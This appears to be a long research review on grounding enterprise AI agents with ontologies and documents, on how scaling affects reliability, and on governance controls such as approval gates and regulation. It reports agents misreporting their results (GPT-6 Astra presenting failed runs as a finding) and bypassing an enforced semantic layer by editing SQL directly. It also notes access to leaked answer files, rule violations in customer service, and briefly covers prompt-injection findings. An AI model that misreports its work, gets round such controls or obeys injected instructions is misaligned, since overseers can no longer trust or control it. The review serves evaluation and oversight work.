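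The clearest test of structure comes from the company Genloop. *Living Context Graphs* (Agrawal, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns business rules from questions with known answers and uses a graph to look up the relevant rules. The system learned from 353 questions about three databases, and the researchers then tested it on 146 new questions that needed the same rules. These were the results with the model unchanged:

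| What the model received | Correct out of 146 |
|---|---|
| Table definitions only | 19 |
| Automatically generated descriptions of the data | 20 |
| Table definitions and the five most similar past questions, with their SQL | 35 |
| Automatic descriptions and the learned rules | 53 |

Removing the graph changed the number of correct answers by at most one per database, but it more than doubled the cost of each query and at least nearly doubled the typical waiting time. The improvement in accuracy came from the rules, which the graph made faster and less expensive to find.

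The questions came from BIRD, a public benchmark, and MotherDuck judged 49 of the 151 reference answers it reviewed to be wrong. Genloop's system may therefore have learned some of the benchmark's mistakes, and 53 out of 146 is still a low score. But a real company's conventions can look just as arbitrary to an outsider, and an employee has to learn them in much the same way.

In another MotherDuck experiment, a formal layer did slightly worse than text. *AI Writes the Semantic Layer* compared plain text with SQL examples against a semantic layer written in a specialised language called Malloy. The questions were about card payment fees, which involve simple data but complicated rules. Models prepared both versions from a manual and 26 sample questions, and a cheaper model then answered about 400 new ones. It scored 100 percent with the text and at most 95 percent with Malloy, which also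 used 2.5 times as many tokens. MotherDuck's *Do AI Agents Need a Semantic Layer?* (2026) attributes this result to models having seen far more SQL than Malloy in training.

### Evidence for formal structure

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (Fitch, 2026). Fitch works at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics and has no apparent product to sell. In his earlier work with a colleague, a 27-billion-parameter model answered all 21 questions about brain-imaging records when it had a formal ontology, but 57 percent when it had SQL tables with the same explanations as comments. Fitch argues that an ontology specifies exactly what each term connects, whereas a table leaves the model to guess.

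The test was small, and software had generated the SQL tables from the ontology, so they may have been harder to use than tables a person would design. Much of the ontology's success also came from its readable text. Accuracy fell to 81 percent without the written comments and to 5 percent with only the structure of the graph.

In Fitch's larger test, which used 1,000 questions about a computer science bibliography, a redesigned ontology raised the share of exactly correct answers from 56.0 to 81.3 percent. The bibliography already had an ontology, so the test compared a clear ontology with a confusing one. In the original, one term returns the name of a journal or conference as text and another returns a link to it, but their names don't indicate which is which. Fitch replaced them with "venueName" and "venue", and software translated the new terms back before running each query. The result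 shows the value of careful definitions, which a company could also write in a document. Model size also mattered. With the clear ontology, moving from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 27-billion-parameter model from the same maker added 30.8 points.

*Calibrated Bayesian Selection of Schema Subgraphs for Database Question Answering* (2026) examined how to choose which tables to show a model when they don't all fit. A graph of the links between tables improved the choice only for databases with more than about seven tables, and it helped more as the number of tables grew. Many public benchmarks use databases smaller than that, so they may understate how much a graph could help a company with thousands of tables.

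### Documents need curation too

A company needs to do more than give a model access to its files. Anthropic (2026) describes how its staff use Claude to answer questions about company data. On its internal tests, Claude scored no higher than 21 percent without a set of written guides and above 95 percent with them. Anthropic then gave Claude thousands of files of past queries and checked that it read them, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. For about 80 percent of the questions that Claude got wrong, the answer was in the files, but Claude did not work out which past query applied to the new question.

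MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* describes the same problem on the card-payment questions. An agent that searched for passages similar to the question never scored above about 88 percent. It reached 100 percent when it could instead read a list of topics, then short summaries, then the full text of the entries it chose. The author had repeatedly adjusted the text on the same questions, so the final score is inflated, but the later test on new questions suggests that good organisation helps. These findings support Tuan and Sanyal's reply that their documents were better than most.

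Somebody also has to check the content. When Anthropic had a model write definitions of business measures from raw tables and past queries, the definitions looked plausible but led to lower accuracy than a smaller set that people had curated. Agrawal and colleagues found that if their system accepted every rule it proposed without checking it against the known answer, it got 29 questions right instead of 53. The content needs continual updating too. Accuracy on Anthropic's tests fell from about 95 percent to 65 within a month because the data kept changing while the guides stayed the same. Anthropic now flags any change to its reporting data that does not come with a change to the guides, and an ontology would need the same upkeep.

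### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

The evidence is mixed on whether better models benefit less or more from grounding. Claude gained less than Qwen in Tuan and Sanyal's experiment, and the advantage of dbt's semantic layer has narrowed since 2023. But Rumiantsau and Fokeev point to older results from BIRD, in which a one-sentence hint with each question added about 5 points for a small early model and 20 for GPT-4.

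A simple model can explain both. Suppose a question depends on one fact. Let *k* be the chance that the model already knows the fact or can work it out, and *u* the chance that it answers correctly once it has the fact. Ignoring lucky guesses, its accuracy is *ku* without grounding and *u* with it, so the gain is

*u* − *ku* = *u*(1 − *k*)

A better model has a higher *u*, which increases the gain, but it may also have a higher *k*, which reduces the gain. Suppose *u* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. For a public fact, such as the definition of the combined ratio, *k* might rise from 0.2 to 0.9, and the gain would fall from 0.40 to 0.09. For a private convention, *k* might stay at zero, and the gain would rise from 0.50 to 0.90.

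How much of a company's knowledge a better model could work out for itself seems to depend on the type of knowledge. Muller-Molina's perfect score suggests that software can discover how an insurance database is structured. In Genloop's test, by contrast, automatic descriptions of the data added only one correct answer out of 146, because the researchers had picked questions that depended on unwritten conventions. An agent can find out by inspecting the data that two columns hold the same supplier numbers, but not whether management counts returned goods in "net sales", unless someone has recorded that decision where the agent can read it.

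So the gain should shrink for public knowledge and for anything evident from the data, but persist for private decisions. This supports a narrower form of the second premise than its advocates usually give. For knowledge that models can find, the main benefit may become saving money. *Cut Text2SQL token costs up to 81%* (Babari, 2026), a post by the graph-database company Neo4j, reports that a semantic layer raised a cheap model's score from two correct answers out of four to all four. For the most capable models, the post emphasises savings of up to 54 percent.

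### Facts to supply and rules to enforce

A well-organised document can give a model a company's sign-off limit of 20,000 yuan, but the company also has to enforce that limit, which a document cannot do. Every condition in Tuan and Sanyal's experiment supplied text, so their finding that documents did as well as an ontology applies only to supplying facts.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev make the same distinction between a document in the prompt and a layer like dbt's, which prevents the model from inventing a measure or combining tables wrongly. Ganz and Perigaud argue that this changes how the system fails. If a question is outside the layer's scope, the user gets an error message, whereas direct SQL tends to produce a plausible wrong number. In the terms of Seck's work on institutional decisions, the layer reduces silent errors even where it answers fewer questions.

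The layer guarantees a correct calculation of the measure the model picks, but the model can pick the wrong one, so Ganz and Perigaud overstate their case when they say that the layer "never silently returns wrong data". Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 87 percent on questions the layer covered. Checking a query's form offers even less protection. In *Enabling Knowledge Graph Understanding at Scale with the EXplore Your Graphs ENgine* (2026), two models received formal descriptions of a knowledge graph and sample facts from it. About 98 percent of their queries ran without error, but none returned the right answer until the models also saw worked examples.

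Enforcement also fails if the agent can bypass it. In early runs of MotherDuck's experiment, agents let Malloy generate the SQL and then edited it directly about 40 percent of the time. The experimenters had to block direct SQL to get a fair test. Anthropic uses only a written instruction to tell its agents to consult the semantic layer first.

None of these experiments measured how often a model breaks a rule it has read. They tested whether the models produced correct numbers, and nothing in the tasks encouraged a forbidden answer. For a sales report, 100 percent accuracy from a text document is better than 95 percent from a formal layer, but a company that uses an agent for payments also has to consider what happens when someone tries to talk the agent out of following a rule.

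MotherDuck still considers the formal layer useful, for reasons its accuracy test did not cover. The layer keeps one shared definition of each measure and lets a few experts control how everyone else calculates it. Whoever has to sign off a result may also find ten lines of Malloy easier to review than the hundreds of lines of SQL they can replace.

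## What larger and newer models improve, and what they do not

The argument's third premise is that scaling does not supply a company's local facts and rules. This is open to serious doubt only if it is read broadly, to mean that a larger model is no better at finding those facts when it has access to them, or at following rules it has read. Researchers can test this broader claim, but few tests change only the size of the model.

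### What scaling laws predict

In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln *p*. With enough data and training, the loss of a model with *N* parameters was close to

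*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. A model ten times as large has a loss 16 percent lower, for instance 2.1 instead of 2.5.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, so each should increase about 3.2 times. With *D* as the number of training tokens, they estimated the loss as

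*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives a loss of 1.99. Its Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.94. The two models took a similar amount of computation to train, and Chinchilla also did better on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

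The drop in loss from 1.99 to 1.94 means that the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 13.6 to 14.4 percent. Neither formula measures reliability at work. The loss is an average over web pages, books and code, and it counts a misplaced comma the same way as a wrong approver's name. A model could lower its loss by predicting recipes better and still misroute expense claims.

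### Size is only one of the things that change

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once. One is post-training, in which developers train a model further on examples and feedback after it has learned from general text. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Similarly, in Yonyou's own tests on graph questions, a model with eight times as many parameters scored only one point higher once both models had received specialised training.

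Models also differ in reasoning time, the amount of text they write to work through a problem before answering. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort first among 74 models on a general index of ability. The model took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on average, and it wrote nearly four times as much text as the median model. A company that ran it at a lower setting might not get the same performance.

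Prices also show that the scale needed for a given level of capability is not fixed. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today would cost about 8 cents in a year. Better chips and software probably account for some of the fall, so a lower price does not prove that a model is smaller. But a company that pays for the largest model available today may be buying an ability that will cost far less next year.

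Leading developers rarely publish parameter counts, so in most comparisons "larger" means the developer sells the model as its bigger or more expensive version, and "newer" covers every change since the last release.

### Reliability over two years of releases

In the Princeton study of agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues tested whether newer models are more dependable as well as more accurate. They ran 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can cancel bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

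Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability rose only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often equally or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more from run to run.

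The newest models in the study fit this pattern. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable, according to the team's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table below averages the dashboard's scores for the 15 agents in three groups of five, from least to most accurate.

| | Least accurate | Middle | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
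| Accuracy | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Robustness to reworded requests | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Tasks with a rule violation | 15% | 7% | 3% |

These figures are more favorable to scale than the study's headline. Overall reliability rises with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92 across the 15 agents. Reliability looks almost flat partly because robustness makes up a third of the score, and 12 of the 15 agents already scored above 0.9 for robustness, which left little room for improvement. The most accurate group fell 0.15 short of a perfect reliability score, and the least accurate group fell 0.27 short.

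The finding about small models and consistency is also weaker than it sounds, because a small model can match a large one on consistency of outcomes simply by failing every time. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeded on 17 percent of tasks and scored 0.80 on this measure, while one that succeeded on 50 percent scored 0.55. The order of actions is better evidence that scale does not help. The most accurate agents were no more consistent in that order than the middle group, so an auditor comparing two runs of the same task would find them just as hard to reconcile.

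Discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are likely to be wrong, barely improved either. The most accurate agent got 80 percent of tasks right but scored only 0.54 on discrimination, where a coin toss would score 0.5. In the customer-service test, most models' stated confidence did not indicate which tasks they had got right. An approval gate that stops only the least confident answers would therefore catch hardly more errors than one that stops a random selection.

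Several features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about model size. Its small models include GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024, so it is partly comparing older models with newer ones. The team used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and a different one might have changed the results. They also turned off randomness in the models' word choice where they could, so a company that leaves it on may see less consistency.

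The comparison between reasoning models, which reason at length, and models that do not is the only one that mostly isolates the effect of reasoning time. Reasoning models were generally more reliable, but they were not significantly more predictable on GAIA or more consistent in customer service.

The benchmarks also needed repairs. While auditing the GAIA scaffold, the team found that agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers and could look them up on public websites. The team blocked both routes before producing the final results. Neither the paper nor the dashboard covers Claude Opus 4.8 or the much more capable models that followed later in 2026.

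### Freelance projects

The strongest evidence for general progress comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test of finished work that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, launched in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours to complete. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the whole deliverable, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan. The agent's score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

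The best agent at launch scored 2.5 percent, equivalent to six of the 240 projects. Scale AI found that 45.6 percent of the failed submissions were of unprofessional quality and 35.7 percent were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, equivalent to 99 projects, so a 2025 prediction that agents would remain unable to do this kind of work would have been badly wrong.

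Some of this increase came from the scaffold, meaning the setup in which the models ran. The scaffold is neither scale nor governance in the sense of business rules and accountable people. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. It also added a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The organisation says the critic improved results but does not say by how much.

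A client's brief also contains most of what the agent needs to know. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and expected progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But they described the tasks as relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole job. Agents on the index do not have to discover that a policy changed last week or that the person named in a document has moved to another department.

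Agents were no more likely to fail at projects that took a person many hours than at quick ones, and they sometimes failed at short tasks such as transcribing music. A manager therefore could not decide what to delegate just by reserving the long projects for people.

### Tasks inside an organisation

Tests modelled on office work show the same rapid progress. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, performance more than doubled between GPT-4o in spring 2024 and GPT-5 in summer 2025, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). A newer benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first in late November 2026, although they judged it poor at software engineering. They also say that Fable 5.2 is too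 expensive to justify using for many tasks.

The best test of the third premise would change only the model. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes close. In late 2025, the researchers gave a range of models the same instructions, the same tools and the same 150 customer-support tasks, written by people with experience of such work. The tasks were set in a simulated online shop for computer parts built by Surge AI, where the researchers work.

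Ritchie and colleagues found that stronger models consistently recovered from misleading search results and weaker ones did not. In one example, a customer asked about graphics cards from a brand called Vortex Labs. The shop's database spelled the name as one word, so a search for the two-word version found nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max all concluded that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious, searched by product name instead and found them.

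The spelling was a local fact, absent from any training data, yet the stronger model got it right without anyone supplying it. This contradicts the broad version of the third premise. The shop could have recorded both spellings in its database, which would have helped the weaker models too, but someone would have had to anticipate the problem. In Fitch's test on a computer science bibliography, the larger model also did far better than the smaller one with the same ontology.

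Even so, the best model in the test, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 percent of the tasks. Weak models mostly chose the wrong tool or filled in its fields incorrectly, whereas strong ones failed to draw conclusions from information they had already found. For instance, GPT-5 had to decide which support tickets were about returns. It missed one from a parent who wanted a refund for a purchase their son had made without permission. The ticket didn't contain the word "return", but the parent mentioned that the package had arrived, so the purchase would have to be sent back.

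Later models have also failed in this way on an organisation's actual work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, marked models by the standards that Epoch AI applies to its own staff. The test covered only six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

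One task was to design a graphic in Epoch's house style. Fable 5.1 received many examples and still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's own designer made a clean one. A house style is local knowledge that people rarely write down in full, and here access to past work was not enough. By contrast, making a basic chart had become so easy for Fable 5.1 that Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these next-generation models met the staff standard.

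### Invented facts

Hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact, has not followed a simple trend. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) studied several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models. The larger and more heavily post-trained models were right more often. But they also tended to give plausible wrong answers to hard questions that early models would have avoided, and people checking the answers often missed the errors. The models still made mistakes on easy questions too, so users could not safely stop checking at any level of difficulty.

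Those models are now old, but OpenAI reported a related pattern in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. On a set of questions about people, o1 invented answers 16 percent of the time, its successor o3 33 percent, and the small o4-mini 48 percent. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's high rate to its more limited knowledge of the world. It said o3 made more claims overall, so more of them were right and more were wrong.

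Training can change this without making the model larger. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compared o4-mini with a later small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, on short factual questions. Their accuracy was similar, at 24 percent for o4-mini and 22 percent for the newer model. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got 75 percent wrong, while the newer model declined about half and got 26 percent wrong. OpenAI argues that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give no credit for answering "I don't know." It also argues that recognizing when to decline can be easier for a small model. A model that can't read Māori can decline any question in the language, while one that can read a little has to estimate whether its answer would be correct.

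By late 2026 obvious errors had become rarer, at least for some users. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its remaining weaknesses were no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. This is one person's impression, and better models can produce errors that are harder to see. In the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a realistic picture of its 3D model. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model itself was untextured and malformed. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in its own experiment, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying.

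Automated checks can miss such errors too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about earlier models. It then estimated that GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 17.9 percent of projects, but human judges had accepted only 6.3 percent. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overestimated the success rates of the newest ones.

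The rate of silent errors, those that checks miss, is *e* × (1 − *f*), where *e* is the model's error rate and *f* is the share of errors that checks catch. Suppose a new model halves *e* from 20 to 10 percent, but its mistakes look so convincing that *f* falls from 70 to 40 percent. The rate of silent errors stays at 6 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company should measure again what share of errors its checks catch whenever it changes the model.

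### Company policy and malicious instructions

The Princeton study measured how often a model breaks a rule it has read, which the experiments with ontologies and documents did not. In the customer-service tasks, Rabanser and colleagues looked for skipped identity checks, incorrect refunds or charges, and changes the customer had not authorised. They also looked for exceptions that an agent made because a customer was upset, threatened to complain or falsely claimed authority.

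The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and each developer's most capable models had the best records. The rules were only text, so this weakens the argument that a model will always treat a company's conditions as soft preferences. The study's overall reliability score leaves out this improvement, one of the clearest, because safety is reported separately. Including safety would not have made the trend much steeper, since most agents already had safety scores close to 1. The improvement is easier to see in the share of tasks with a violation.

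Incorrect amounts remained the most common violation. Ordinary software can calculate a refund exactly, so a company can remove this risk cheaply without waiting for a better model.

The evidence is too weak to justify relying on a written rule to control payments. An agent that broke no rules on 26 tasks could still break them on up to about 11 percent of similar tasks, at the 95 percent confidence level. Running the same tasks five times adds little information. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged whether the agents had broken the rules, even when those agents were built on much stronger models.

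The study also left out deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in a document that tell an agent to ignore its user. An agent that resists an angry customer may still obey a disguised command. In a 2024 benchmark called AgentDojo, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often tried to carry out the attacker's request and failed. As agents improve, that accidental protection disappears, and resistance has to come from training or from limits on what the agent can do.

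An attacker can also try repeatedly, so average performance is a poor guide to safety. If a malicious instruction works once in 100 attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If a better model cut the success rate to one in 10,000, that chance would fall to about 1 percent. A payment system that refuses any unapproved transfer would block all 100 attempts to make one, unless the attacker could also obtain approval.

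### Which parts of trust rise with scale

Most of the evidence for improvement concerns newer models, and only some of it concerns larger ones.

| Part of trust | Larger models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of finished work | Not tested separately from other changes | Much better: from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects |
| Finding and using local facts within reach | Better in Fitch's test with a fixed ontology | Better, but still below one organisation's staff standard |
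| Knowing private decisions that nobody recorded | No gain | No gain |
| Calibration | Generally better | Better |
| Knowing which answers are likely to be wrong | Not clearly established | Better in customer service, not on open-ended tasks |
| Same outcome on every run | Often no better | Only modest consistency |
| Coping with tool failures and new data formats | Generally better | Little room left to improve on current tests |
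| Coping with reworded requests | Varies between models | Modest gains |
| Following written company rules | Generally better | Much better, on 26 tasks |
| Not inventing facts | More knowledge, but possibly more guessing | Mixed; depends heavily on training |
| Resisting malicious instructions | More capable models were easier to attack in 2024 | Unmeasured in the Princeton study |
| Avoiding rare but severe failures | Unmeasured: too few tasks | Unmeasured: too few tasks |
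| Accountability | Not something a test of a model can measure | Not something a test of a model can measure |

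## Institutional governance: how it works and whether it works

Evidence about accountability has to come from the organisations that use a model, because testing the model can't show whether anyone is accountable for its decisions. Companies used roles, approval rules, records and audits to control the work of clerks and spreadsheets long before they applied them to AI. It is less clear how well these controls work on AI, because most published accounts describe the controls and few measure the results.

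### An expense claim under governance

Before an agent routes any expense claims, such as the finance department's claim for 42,000 yuan, the company should enter the agent in an inventory that lists every AI system in use with its purpose, data and permissions. The company needs this list because it can't suspend an agent it doesn't know about. Sure describes companies where departments set up their own assistants and agents until nobody knows which systems exist or what data they can reach.

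Each entry needs a named owner, here the finance director, who decides what the agent may do and is accountable for its actions. Someone else should test the agent. For US banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts with the skill, independence and standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A junior analyst who reports to the finance director might have the skill but would lack the independence and standing.

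The company then decides how much control the agent needs, usually by assigning it to a risk tier. Partnership on AI's *Four Facets of Responsible Enterprise AI Governance*, a summary of a forum held with JPMorganChase, recommends judging the use as well as the model, since the same model can draft a newsletter or release a payment. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, applies the idea to single decisions and defines their risk as

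*R* = *I*(1 − *C*)

where *I* is the severity of a wrong decision and *C* is confidence in the evidence, both from 0 to 1. If the 42,000-yuan claim has a severity of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, its risk is 0.05. A taxi fare with a severity of 0.01 and a confidence of only 0.6 has a risk of 0.004. The larger claim should go to a person first, even though the system is surer about it. Sarker would also refuse to automate a decision that rests on a superseded policy, however high the confidence. Sarker has tried the formula only on simulated decisions, and it depends on a good estimate of *C*. In the Princeton reliability study, most models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which customer-service tasks they had got right.

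Before release, staff run the agent on old claims whose correct route they know. They can also run it in shadow mode, where it processes live claims but nobody acts on its output. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

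When the claim arrives, the agent proposes a route and the approval gate holds the payment for sign-off. The log should record the rule version, each tool call, and who approved the claim and when. Sure's minimum record for a document search also includes the reason the system allowed or refused access.

Monitoring continues after release. If approvers usually reroute 2 percent of claims and the figure jumps to 8 percent after a reorganisation, the likely cause is an outdated approval chart, but someone has to be watching the figure to notice. If a claim has already gone to the wrong person, an incident review should establish why and lead to a changed rule, test or permission. Someone also needs the power to stop the agent, and a manual way to process claims while it is stopped. Without a manual process, a manager may hesitate to stop the agent at the end of a financial quarter.

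### Approval before or after the action

A company can have a reviewer examine each day's payments the next morning, or it can use software that blocks any payment without an approval. Seck calls the first supervised execution and the second governed execution. They differ most when something goes wrong. If the reviewer is ill for a week, the first company keeps making unchecked payments, while the second company's payments wait in a queue.

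Cognitive Core, Seck's system, requires approval before executing a decision. It divides a decision into nine types of reasoning step, each with specified fields to fill in. A "verify" step, for example, lists the rules it checked and any violations. A "challenge" step argues against the proposed decision, and a "reflect" step judges whether the objection is sound. Ordinary software controls some of the order, so the model cannot skip the challenge after the system drafts a decision.

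A "govern" step then assigns each decision to one of four review tiers. Decisions in the "auto" and "spot check" tiers take effect, and reviewers check a sample of the "spot check" decisions. The "gate" and "hold" tiers suspend the decision. The system can move a case above the default tier but not below it, and the software resumes a gated case only after a reviewer approves it.

The gate is strictly enforced for cases that reach it, but a language model helps decide which cases do. Software supplies some warning signs, such as the share of applicable rules that the system checked. But if the model fails to recognise a doubtful case, it could assign the case to "spot check", and the decision would take effect. A fixed rule requiring approval for every claim above 20,000 yuan does not have this weakness.

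A gate also controls only the actions that pass through it. If the agent has a password for the company's online bank, a gate in the expense software will not stop a transfer. Sure uses "policy drift" for the more general problem of a written policy that is never implemented in the tools and prompts of the running system. A simple test of whether governance has been implemented is whether it prevents the agent from doing something it could do before. Removing the bank password meets this test, unlike issuing a statement of principles.

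When mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, such as misfiled receipts, the time a person spends approving actions in advance may cost more than the errors it would prevent.

### What outside rules require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the expense agent, mapping would mean identifying whom a misrouted claim harms, measuring would mean calculating an error rate, and managing would mean deciding what to do about it. Governing covers who does this work and under what policy. As Sarker notes, the framework deliberately leaves the details to each organisation, so a company can follow it without installing any particular gate.

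ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also published in 2023, is more formal. It sets requirements for an AI management system, including a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and the correction of failings. An outside body can certify that a company meets them. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so a certified company may still have an agent that sends claims to the wrong person.

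US banks have worked under rules of this kind since 1997, when one of their regulators issued guidance on credit-scoring models. Broader guidance on model risk followed in 2011. The April 2026 version covers inventories, clear roles, validation, monitoring and documentation. It also calls for banks to validate models bought from suppliers who won't reveal the code. Companies that rent a language model usually can't see its code either. But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, described as "novel and rapidly evolving", as well as deterministic rule-based software. If a bank used Yonyou's LOM-action, the guidance would therefore cover neither the language model nor the rules that govern it.

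The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They also expect a bank's own risk management to cover the tools that the guidance excludes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies would soon request information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

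The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it is law and carries fines. Article 26 sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and credit scoring. These organisations must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. An agent that only routes expense claims would probably not count as high-risk, but one that also rated employees' conduct might.

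These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 26's requirement that overseers have authority is the one most likely to change what happens at work, because reviewers who can't reject a system's decisions have no control over it.

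### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has put several of these controls into contracts. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from approved treatment pathways, even when no one is monitoring it. These pathways contain no oral medicines and exclude severe acne.

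Human oversight decreases in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 400 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample.

Reports differ on how physicians review the AI's prescriptions in Utah's pilot. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), one physician approves the first prescriptions, reviews are daily in the second stage, and the final sample is weekly. In the company's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve the first prescriptions, reviews are at least weekly in the second stage, and the final sample is 10 percent each month. In that version, a physician also reviews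 every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a person. Moving to the next stage requires 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

These conditions detect common problems more reliably than rare ones. If physicians would agree with only 90 percent of the system's prescriptions in the long run, the system would have about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 percent agreement in a test of 100 prescriptions. But seeing no serious events in 100 patients is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate of almost 3 percent. After 500 patients, the limit is 0.6 percent. In the final stage, if five patients a month received a harmful prescription without reporting a problem, a 10 percent sample would have a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but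 it would not be for heart medicine.

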